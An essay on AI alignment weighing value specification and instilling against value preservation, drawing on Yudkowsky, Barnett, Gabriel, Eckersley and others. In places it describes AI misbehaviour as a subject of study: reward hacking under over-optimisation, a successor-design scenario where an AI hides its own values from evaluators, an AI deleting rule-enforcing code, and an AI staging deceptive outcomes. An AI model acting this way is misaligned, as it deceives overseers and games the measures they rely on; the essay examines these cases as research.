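# Whether the hard part of AI safety is getting values right or keeping them right

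## Two tasks: giving an AI the right values and keeping them

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists five things "what people want" could mean: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Values matter most once a system is powerful enough to act without waiting for orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015): if an extremely capable agent exists, what it wants will probably happen.

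Making a powerful AI safe through its values involves at least two tasks. Its developers must give it the right values, and those values must then stay right as the system changes. People disagree about which task is harder, and so about where research effort should go.

The right values here are humane values, meaning what people would want on reflection rather than what they happen to want now. The term comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what we wish we were. In its simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so the man wants box B in the sense that matters here.

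Getting the values right has two parts, specification and instilling. Specification means stating, directly or through a procedure, which values an AI should have. Instilling means making the AI act on those values, since a system could store a full and accurate account of human ethics and still act on different values. The other task, preservation, means keeping the values the same through further training, changes the AI makes to itself, and the creation of later systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states that preservation is needed because two systems whose values match perfectly now may not match later. An unintended change of this sort is called value drift.

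Some writers divide the work differently. The "value loading problem", a term Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers both specification and instilling. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates them under other names. "Outer alignment" concerns the gap between the goal the programmers intend and the objective that training rewards. "Inner alignment" concerns the gap between that objective and the one the trained system pursues. These correspond closely but not exactly to specification and instilling, because inner alignment applies only to systems that search through options for those that score well on some internal objective. A system that has only habits, and no such objective, can still fail to act on the values its developers chose.

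Both tasks remain unfinished. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes representing human intentions as a collection of specific requirements, then asking whether success on the requirements used in training extends to new ones. The paper leaves open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture what people intend, and when learning will carry over to requirements the system has never met.

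### One example, three failures

One example that has recurred in this subject for two decades comes from a serious proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted future machines to love people. He suggested starting with simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had produced it. He warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

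In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an AI built to produce smiles would end badly even if it learned a concept that covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so everything looks fine. Once it is strong enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This is a failure of specification, because the AI learned the target its makers gave it and the target was a bad one.

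The AI might also learn some other target. Yudkowsky imagines training data in which a few smiles are labelled positive, and frowns, cats and boats are labelled negative. Later the AI comes across a microscopic smiley-face. A rule that counts it as a smile fits the training data, and so does a rule that leaves it out. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Each labelled image halves the number of candidate rules, so a million labels reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million. Which of the remaining rules the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

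Hibbard dismissed this example in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), objecting that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley-faces from human faces. Yudkowsky answers that telling two pictures apart is easy, but knowing which category a new picture belongs in is hard, because that depends on what the person sorting them cares about. Hibbard seems right about this particular case, since a developer who has heard of the smiley-face problem can add smiley-faces to the negative examples, but doing so doesn't help with cases nobody has thought of.

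When people specify a target through examples and an AI generalises wrongly, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the examples or in the learning. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a clearer case, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the red objects, navigating as skilfully as before, even though the reward rule was correct. Developers could fail to instil the right values in the same way if they rewarded an AI for making people truly happy, but happy people always smiled in the training situations, and the AI learned to pursue smiles.

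Now suppose both jobs went well, and the AI pursues happiness as people would understand it on reflection. It starts redesigning itself to run faster. The new design needs a compact test for whether people are happy, and checking for smiles agrees with the old, slower judgement in every case the AI tries. The AI adopts the test, and several redesigns later nothing of the original judgement is left. The result is the same smiley-faces as before, but this is a failure of preservation, which better moral philosophy or training data at the start would not have prevented.

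### Writing a goal down and training one in

In the older picture of AI, a programmer writes the goal into the program, usually as a utility function. This rule assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The function is in an identifiable part of the program, so a programmer can read it and copy it exactly.

Developers instead make present-day language models in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model is a network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months, uses billions or trillions of examples, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. It includes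 fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, often according to human preferences. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

A specification reaches the model indirectly, as example answers, ratings or written principles. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, uses a long prose document. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announces this document, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and is used at various stages of training. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. The constitution is an attempt to specify Claude's values, and such a shortfall would be a failure to instil them.

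After training, it is also unclear what there is to preserve. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the system's behaviour depends only on what it learned, and no longer on the training objective. The system may not have a goal at all. A trained network may be good at a task without pursuing it, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything. The values of such a model are fairly stable dispositions. They are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and another round of training can change all of these together.

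### Three settings for preservation

The usual setting for value drift today is further training by people. Developers keep a released model current through repeated fine-tuning, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and training meant to add facts or a skill may also alter the model's values, even if the AI does nothing to cause it. Sometimes developers change the values deliberately to correct a mistake. That is not drift, and an AI that resisted every change to its values would also keep the mistaken ones.

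A second possibility is that the AI makes the change itself, by altering its own code, weights, memory or training, so its own reasoning affects the outcome. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) cites an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that any intelligent system has reason to protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system share it. However, the paper also finds that an agent which optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially fast.

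An AI may also build a successor, a later system that it designs or trains in whole or in part. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats creating a successor from scratch and loading values into it as an alternative to making an existing agent more capable with the same values. An AI that builds a successor from scratch has to specify values and instill them, as a human developer would. Writers often count building a successor as self-modification, and the two do overlap.

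AI systems already help shape their successors in a mild way. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train future versions of Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents a more worrying case as a test question. An AI is designing its successor and can either align it with the official specification, giving up its own preferences, or pass on its own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. The second option preserves the AI's values perfectly, but it is plainly the wrong choice. The specification people settled on should carry over from one system to the next, and the AI's own values are a safe substitute for it only if they were instilled successfully.

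### Yudkowsky's ranking of 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is best known for its proposal that an AI should act on what humankind would want if it knew more and thought faster. It opens, though, with a ranking of the work. "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, has three requirements:

1. Maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself. An abstract invariant is a description of the target that stays fixed while the rest of the system changes. Yudkowsky called this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".
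2. Choosing something nice to do with the AI. He put this about midway in difficulty between the other two.
3. Designing a framework for an invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species. "This is the hard part," he wrote.

Yudkowsky thought that maintaining the invariant, which is preservation, was the easiest of the three requirements. He placed the choice of moral content in the middle. The hardest is the technical problem of building a target that leads to what the designer expected when a powerful system pursues it. He illustrated this with the AI that learned to make humans smile, and with an AI whose "reward button" people press when it pleases them, which ends up filling the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing reward. Neither failure comes from anyone having bad morals. Yudkowsky compared choosing the content to explaining why you want to fly to London,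 and the rest to explaining a Boeing 747. He also thought that people spend too long on content because it is easy to argue about.

The hard part includes both specification and instilling. Developers have to state a good intention precisely enough to build, and the trained system may acquire a goal that nobody stated.

He also thought that even an easy problem had to be solved. The essay also lists ways to wipe out the human species. One is to build a self-modifying system that keeps no fixed target, as directed evolution would. Another is to build a system that improves itself with near-certain reliability and keeps its invariant throughout, but whose builders don't understand the invariant well enough to know what it will do. The second system kills everyone even though it preserves its invariant perfectly.

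The ranking is only one researcher's judgement. The researcher gives it in a few lines, doesn't argue for why preservation should be straightforward, and jokes that the essay will be out of date within weeks. The judgement also applies only to theory, not engineering, and only to an invariant that somebody has already specified well. A language model contains no such invariant. Its developers have a prose document, a collection of ratings and a set of weights, and it isn't obvious what preserving an invariant would mean for these.

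Only three years earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had divided the problem differently. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* separated the content of good decisions, the ability to learn that content, and the "structure" that makes an AI want to learn it. He guessed that learning was harder than structure in absolute terms, but held that structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI, since anyone building a very intelligent machine would have to solve learning anyway. He also told designers to plan for the worst, which meant good values would have to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, world-view, architecture and philosophy. He told them not to rely on reassuring assumptions, such as that the AI would be made of neural networks opaque to itself and would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals. Today's models are at least that opaque, but it is unclear how long they will lack that skill.

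Which task is harder matters because researchers are scarce and the tasks call for different people. Specifying values takes moral philosophy and ways of finding out what people would want, while instilling them mostly takes machine learning. Work on preserving them has drawn on logic for agents that rewrite themselves, and it also requires repeated testing of models that people retrain. There may also not be time for several attempts, since Yudkowsky suspects that the first system smarter than its makers may have to be right on the first try.

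Because every task has to succeed, effort on the weakest one tends to help most. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating the tasks as independent, that specification has a 20% chance of success, instilling 50% and preservation 90%. The chance that all three succeed is 9%. Making preservation certain raises it to 10%, while doubling the chance of success on specification raises it to 18%. If the estimates for specification and preservation were swapped, preservation would be the better place to work. However, this calculation leaves out how much effort each improvement takes. A task can be hard because effort barely improves its chance of success, and then the same years of work might do more good on an easier one.

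## Why humane values are hard to specify

Yudkowsky counted specification as part of the hard work, and the usual case for that view has three premises. Human values have many parts that don't reduce to one another. A description that leaves out or distorts one of these parts can lead to a terrible result. And a powerful system that optimises for the description will tend to find the situations where the description is wrong. The argument needs all three premises. If omissions and distortions did little harm, a rough description would do, and if no system optimised very hard, people might never encounter its mistakes.

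### Simple moral theories as goals

If everything people value came down to one thing, such as pleasure, someone could write it down. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) tests this idea with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told.

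They then imagine a very powerful AI with one moral theory after another as its goal. An AI that maximises pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single blissful experience. If only human pleasure counts, it might alter our brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as anything can. An AI that minimises human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that maximises the satisfaction of desires might rewrite people's desires if that is easier than satisfying them, which is more likely because those desires conflict.

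Adding rules doesn't obviously help. If a rule isn't one of the AI's goals, the AI has reason to get around it, for instance by deleting the code that enforces it. If the rule is one of its goals, as with "do not harm humans", somebody has to define "harm" and "human". Defining harm as pain raises the same problem as pleasure did.

These cases depend on readers disliking the results. That dislike is evidence that people value something besides pleasure or the absence of suffering, but it doesn't show how many other things they value. Muehlhauser and Helm also admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail, and they name thirteen they leave untested, including rule utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

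Muehlhauser and Helm therefore turn to psychology. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. Some who had chosen a solemn-faced woman praised the smile of the woman in the photograph they were given. Another study involved a patient whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. When researchers showed the word "walk" to only the right half, he got up. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite findings that moral judgements shift with the smell of fresh bread, and that the brain values things through at least two systems. One repeats actions that have brought rewards before, while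 the other predicts the likely outcome of an action.

This is good evidence that developers can't learn people's values just by asking. It is weaker evidence that values are complex, because a person with a single simple value could misreport it too. It also concerns what people want now, not what they would want on reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest that values might become simpler on reflection, and that the brain's outcome-based system might contain a hidden utility function that researchers could extract.

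### Leaving out one part

The second premise takes its name from Yudkowsky's essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009), in which he imagined an AI whose makers had captured all of human values except one component. If they left out boredom, the future might be one excellent experience repeated endlessly. If they left out the desire for contact with reality, everyone might end up in a pleasant simulation. If they left out consciousness, there might be no one left to experience anything.

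Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical model of this worry by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The model describes the world by a list of features, all of them good. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. An optimiser maximises a proxy, a stand-in for what people care about that counts only some of the features. In this model, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because the optimiser could otherwise trade some of it for a little more of a feature the proxy does count.

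In Neth's example, people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best possible situation has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each and an optimiser maximises happiness alone. Happiness rises to about 4.25 and beauty falls to zero, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

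However, if the world starts with 2 of each, the same optimisation raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Leaving a feature out of the proxy does harm only if there was enough of it to lose, or if its lowest level is bad enough. Neth makes this objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose guarantee of harm applies only when the missing feature can fall far enough. People could perhaps put up with a world without beauty, but if the proxy leaves out human survival, the lowest level is extinction.

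A complete list of values isn't sufficient either, because an AI can give them the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the same two features as its owners, meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals too much weight, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove more generally that, among the outcomes where nobody can improve one feature without worsening another, the one people like least is the AI's favourite under some set of weights on the correct features. How bad that outcome is depends on the trade-offs the world allows, and in some cases it is tolerable.

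### Optimising for a flawed score

The third premise is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A language model can give three answers to a question, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before any optimisation, it gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The developers reward it with a score that is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. The answers rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on the irrelevant part, so they score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 overall.

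The score looks sensible in ordinary use because the first answer is better than the second and scores higher. The third answer is the worst of the three but has the highest score, and it is so rare that testers might not see it.

A formula that Cross and colleagues use, the Boltzmann optimiser, shows what happens as optimisation gets stronger. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(*k* × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number *k* stands for optimising power. With these three answers it gives:

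| Optimising power *k* | Chance of the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it shifts the model from the second answer to the first. Past that point, true quality falls, eventually well below where it started, while the score keeps rising. Developers who watched only the score would think training was going well.

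Researchers have measured the same pattern in real models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human raters and optimised another model against a learned imitation of it. As the optimised model moved further from its starting behaviour, its gold score first rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, links this kind of divergence to longer answers, flattery and made-up reasoning.

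*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that got worse at legal reasoning after being trained for it. On 320 test examples, the model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The researchers could detect the decline because they had the correct answers to compare with. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for humane values, so a similar failure would be much harder to notice.

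### Whether a small error has to be fatal

These examples show that optimising for a flawed target can go badly wrong. Some people go further and argue that any error in the target ruins the future once a powerful enough system optimises for it.

One theorem seems to support the view that humane values are hard to specify. Suppose developers can guarantee that an AI's values differ noticeably from human values in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. Cross and colleagues prove that, however strict this guarantee is, some catastrophic set of values satisfies it. They construct one by taking human values and changing them only in and very close to the situation people would consider worst, so that the AI ranks it highest. The change affects too few situations to violate the guarantee, but a strong enough optimiser will bring about that worst situation.

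Cross and colleagues add that such values exist in theory but look unnatural. They have no estimate of how likely training is to produce these values, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a formal argument supports the fragility of human values. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart". Slightly wrong values may agree with the right ones in familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where they may not. If they don't, the outcome that scores best on the wrong values is no better than a random one when judged by the right values, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it needs an account of when and why the two sets of values stop agreeing.

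Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as AI. People's values differ slightly, so the argument implies that almost anyone else's ideal future would be worthless to you. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept the endless repetition or the simulated lives that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy all value. Unless people's values would converge on reflection, which nobody has shown, small differences in values must sometimes leave a future that is still worth having. Carlsmith expects that many people's ideal futures would be far better than an empty one. That seems right, and it makes the strongest version of the claim that value is fragile hard to believe.

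Fragility requires a description of values that is badly wrong somewhere, because small errors can cause only a small loss. Suppose an AI rates every possible situation within 0.01 of its true value, on a scale from 0 to 1. At worst it overrates the outcome it picks by 0.01 and underrates the best one by 0.01, so it loses at most 0.02. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary of the theorems, Cross accepts that closeness everywhere would rule out the worst cases, but doubts that anyone could guarantee that closeness, since one localised error would break it.

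Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose objection Carlsmith cites, thinks that the usual examples involve an unusually destructive kind of error. They leave out a whole component, like a description of a face that omits the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces also makes mistakes, but its output usually looks very much like a face. An AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples might likewise make milder errors than a hand-written definition would. She adds that imperfect values need not be disastrous if AI gains influence gradually and people can correct it as they go.

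Grace's reply considerably weakens the examples from 2009, and it is stronger now that language models can describe human values in great detail. But it doesn't address over-optimisation. A system that produces typical faces stays close to its training examples, while a search for the highest-scoring face may produce something strange. The imitation score in Gao and colleagues' experiment was learned, and optimising hard for it still made the results worse.

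### When moral intuitions contradict each other

So far the difficulty has been in describing values accurately. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that no utility function could be accurate, because strong moral intuitions contradict each other. He draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions, all of which apply when other things are equal:

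1. Quality: some population of people with equal and excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Inequality aversion: take any well-off group, and any two lower levels of welfare. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
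3. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first population is better.
4. Dominance addition: making everyone who exists better off, and adding more people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.

These conditions can't all be true, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 is an excellent life and that 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living. Start with a thousand people at 100, and suppose that under the quality condition no population of lives barely worth living is better than this one. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1, which is no worse by dominance addition. Now put everyone at 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good by inequality aversion. Then raise everyone to 3, which is better by egalitarian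 dominance. The huge population at 3 is therefore better than the thousand people at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so it can't rank outcomes in a circle, and every such function therefore violates at least one of the conditions. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people doesn't help, since the result is still a utility function. Combining several theories with weights doesn't help either. For example, if total welfare counts without limit in the combination, a large enough population of barely tolerable lives will eventually rank highest.

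Eckersley proposes making the AI uncertain about its objective. It could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Every definite ranking breaks at least one of the four steps above, so their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must have a chance of 25% or more. The AI could then ask people for help, or choose among the options reasonably likely to be best. Eckersley admits that none of these strategies is ideal.

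He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended goals would almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents would mostly tolerate others.

The theorem is sound, but its implications for humane values are weaker than they first seem. On reflection, people might give up one of its conditions, and some philosophers already accept that an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives could be best. Eckersley replies that building that view into an AI would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about it. Such disagreement is a good reason for caution, but a correct ranking could still exist.

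### Whose values

Disagreement would remain a problem even if each person's values were consistent and easy to describe. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI could follow. Suppose a smoker asks an AI to order cigarettes. If it follows his instructions literally, it might order ten thousand packs because he forgot to give a number. If it follows his intentions, it orders the usual amount. If it follows the preferences his behaviour reveals, it might order more before he asks, even if he is addicted and wants to quit. If it follows the preferences he would have if he were informed and rational, it might suggest nicotine patches. If it serves his interests, it protects his health even if he objects. If it follows values, it does what it morally ought to do, which includes considering the children who live with him.

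Gabriel finds faults in every option for what AI should follow. People sometimes intend harm. Many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want very little. Even a fully informed person can want to hurt others, and stealing may be in a person's interest without being right. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow values, partly because moral principles can combine respect for what people ask with limits on what they may ask for.

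That choice addresses many of the problems that arise when an AI serves a single person, but it makes disagreement between people harder to avoid. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about what makes a life go well. They disagree much more about how to weigh one person's claims against another's, and whether animals and future people count. Somebody has to choose the principles, and others may reasonably object.

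Gabriel therefore wants developers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. This turns part of an ethical problem into a political one, which may not be easier but doesn't require people to settle their moral disagreements first. He also doubts that developers can solve the technical problem now and choose the values later, because the training method may limit which values people can give an AI. Reinforcement learning, for example, maximises a total, which suits utilitarianism better than it suits individual rights.

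### Three meanings of "intractable"

People who call specification intractable may mean that it is hard, that nobody can do it in time, or that it is impossible in principle, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The arguments from complexity, fragility and over-optimisation support the claim that humane values are hard to specify. Together they make a good case against short definitions of those values and against optimising without limit for any imperfect target. They don't show that the task is hopeless, and Yudkowsky didn't think they did. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) he described the wider problem as "solvable, but not simply or trivially so".

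The claim that nobody can specify humane values in time depends on how long the work takes and when powerful AI arrives, and none of those arguments includes a date. The Golem Genie's fifty-year deadline is just a detail of the thought experiment. Muehlhauser and Helm do have some evidence about how long the work takes, since philosophers have spent thousands of years looking for a satisfying moral theory without finding one. But philosophers were mostly looking for the true theory, and an AI may only need principles that are fair and safe enough, or a procedure for improving them.

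Eckersley's theorems come closest to supporting the claim that humane values can't be specified. They rule out a single complete ranking that respects every intuition on his list, but they allow a ranking that drops one, or an objective that is explicitly uncertain. The spike theorem shows that a certain kind of test can't exclude every catastrophic set of values, but it doesn't show that nobody could state the right ones. Disagreement might be a more serious obstacle, though nobody knows whether people's values would stay far apart however long they reflected. If they did, there would be no single set of humane values to specify, and the most anyone could specify would be a fair way of living with the differences.

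## Why an AI that can describe human values may not act on them

An AI might learn humane values by studying people, even if nobody could write those values down. Hibbard, who wanted machines to love people, defended this idea in a 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then head of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to learn what people value. He compared values to language. Linguists spent generations writing rules for language, but software based on those rules worked poorly, and software that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better.

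Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values, but he didn't think it would therefore act on them. A con artist may know exactly what his victims care about and use it against them. Muehlhauser thought a vast number of possible goals would lead a superintelligent machine to wipe people out. "Learn human values and satisfy them" is one specific goal that somebody has to build in.

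Hibbard also argued that every reasonable person thinks human extinction is the worst possible outcome, so even an imperfect combination of people's values should rule it out. Muehlhauser answered that many people think some fates are worse than extinction, and that some philosophers think it would be better if nobody existed. An AI could also prevent extinction by keeping people in zoos. In response to a similar example, Hibbard said that people value liberty, so an AI with an accurate model of their values wouldn't treat them that way.

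That reply works only if the AI acts on its model of human values, which was the point in dispute. Muehlhauser thought most of the difficulty was in building an AI that could pursue such a goal at all, because a reinforcement learner pursues its reward instead. Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution. He worried more that AI would serve a rich and powerful minority. That danger arises only if developers can make an AI act on the values they choose.

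### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the distinction its best-known name in the essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013). He was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought the usual disaster stories were self-contradictory. Loosemore argued that if an AI took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip, it would be too confused about the world to be dangerous.

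Bensinger replied that the AI could understand exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Similarly, sex evolved to feel good because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this don't give up contraception.

Bensinger thought programmers couldn't fix this by telling the AI to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to understand them, because they have to write that instruction into an early, weak version that doesn't yet understand the words. They must therefore translate "what we really mean" into a test that this version can apply. If the test is slightly off, the AI improves itself in the wrong direction, and by the time it understands the mistake, it has no reason to correct it.

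Language models have changed that order, because pre-training gives them a good grasp of words such as "honest" and "harm" before post-training does much to shape their behaviour. Developers can therefore refer to these concepts without defining them in code. This removes a large part of Bensinger's argument about timing, but a model that understands a value still may not act on it.

### What GPT-4 showed about specification

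GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to most ethical questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment.

Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem. Solving it would mean having an explicit function that people can consult and that rates any outcome roughly as an ordinary person would. He distinguishes this from getting an AI to understand human values, because an AI that merely understands them could lie or stay silent.

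He then argues that MIRI presented this problem as hard. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

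Barnett thought GPT-4 already did much of what the value identification problem required. People could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected later models that handle images and other media to do this well enough to serve as the function the problem called for. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the problem was completely solved.

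One objection is that human-level moral judgement isn't good enough for a superintelligence. Barnett answers with Yudkowsky's own essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes only for her to be farther from its centre, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. Yudkowsky wrote that a finite description could capture every judgement you would make. Barnett takes this to mean that the task was to extract judgements people already have, not to discover an ideal morality beyond them.

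A year later, Barnett conceded that his careless wording had led people to misread him and restated his main point. He said that around 2015, many people who wrote about AI safety expected a general AI to follow a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models instead usually do what the user meant. This is a stronger point than his original one because it concerns what models do as well as what they can say. If a model reliably carries out people's intentions in ordinary tasks, its developers have instilled some disposition to do so, even if nobody knows how far it extends.

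### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had confused an AI's predictions with its preferences. He said he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because developers would have to instill complicated preferences in the AI, using methods that were unreliable even for simple ones. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. A working machine would need them, but they don't solve the main problem.

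Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and he does say so repeatedly in his post. Yudkowsky's reply is still relevant to what we can conclude from GPT-4, but it does little to show that MIRI had expected a usable description of human values to be so easy to obtain.

Soares said the hard part of specification is finding concepts that stay good when a powerful optimiser pursues them, rather than knowing to call for help when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. An AI might be unsure whether its objective is what people value or what people approve of. It could find out by constructing an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, then seeing whether they approve. Even if the AI had answered many ordinary dilemmas correctly, we couldn't tell from those answers which of the two objectives it would pursue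 after that test.

Bensinger defended the cauldron example, saying MIRI had used a children's film to illustrate a gap in theory. Nobody could write a simple formal description of a powerful optimiser that would fill a bucket without dangerous side effects, even though the task seems simple. A real AI that fills buckets doesn't supply that description. In a comment that Barnett quotes, Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would get so good at language so early. But he asked how anyone would use this skill to control a superintelligence.

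One proposal is to have the AI ask a language model what is good. A participant sympathetic to MIRI objected that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks this would align a superintelligence. Another participant replied that people on the phone are slow and don't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning. That seems a real advantage, but the rest of the system would still have to act on the advice. A strong optimiser might also look for plans that the language model rates too highly, as happened with the flawed scores in the previous section.

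One reader of the exchange noticed that part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett mostly means the judgements people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers mostly mean what people would conclude after much more reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence that values in Barnett's sense are easier to specify than many people expected. It is much weaker evidence about values in MIRI's sense, because its answers come from people who haven't done that reflection.

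### What would count as evidence

Barnett asked his critics to name a kind of moral judgement that people can make but models won't be able to make by, say, 2028. He also offered to bet against anyone who doubted that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. In his view, if models keep succeeding at such judgements, people should become more confident that specifying human values is tractable.

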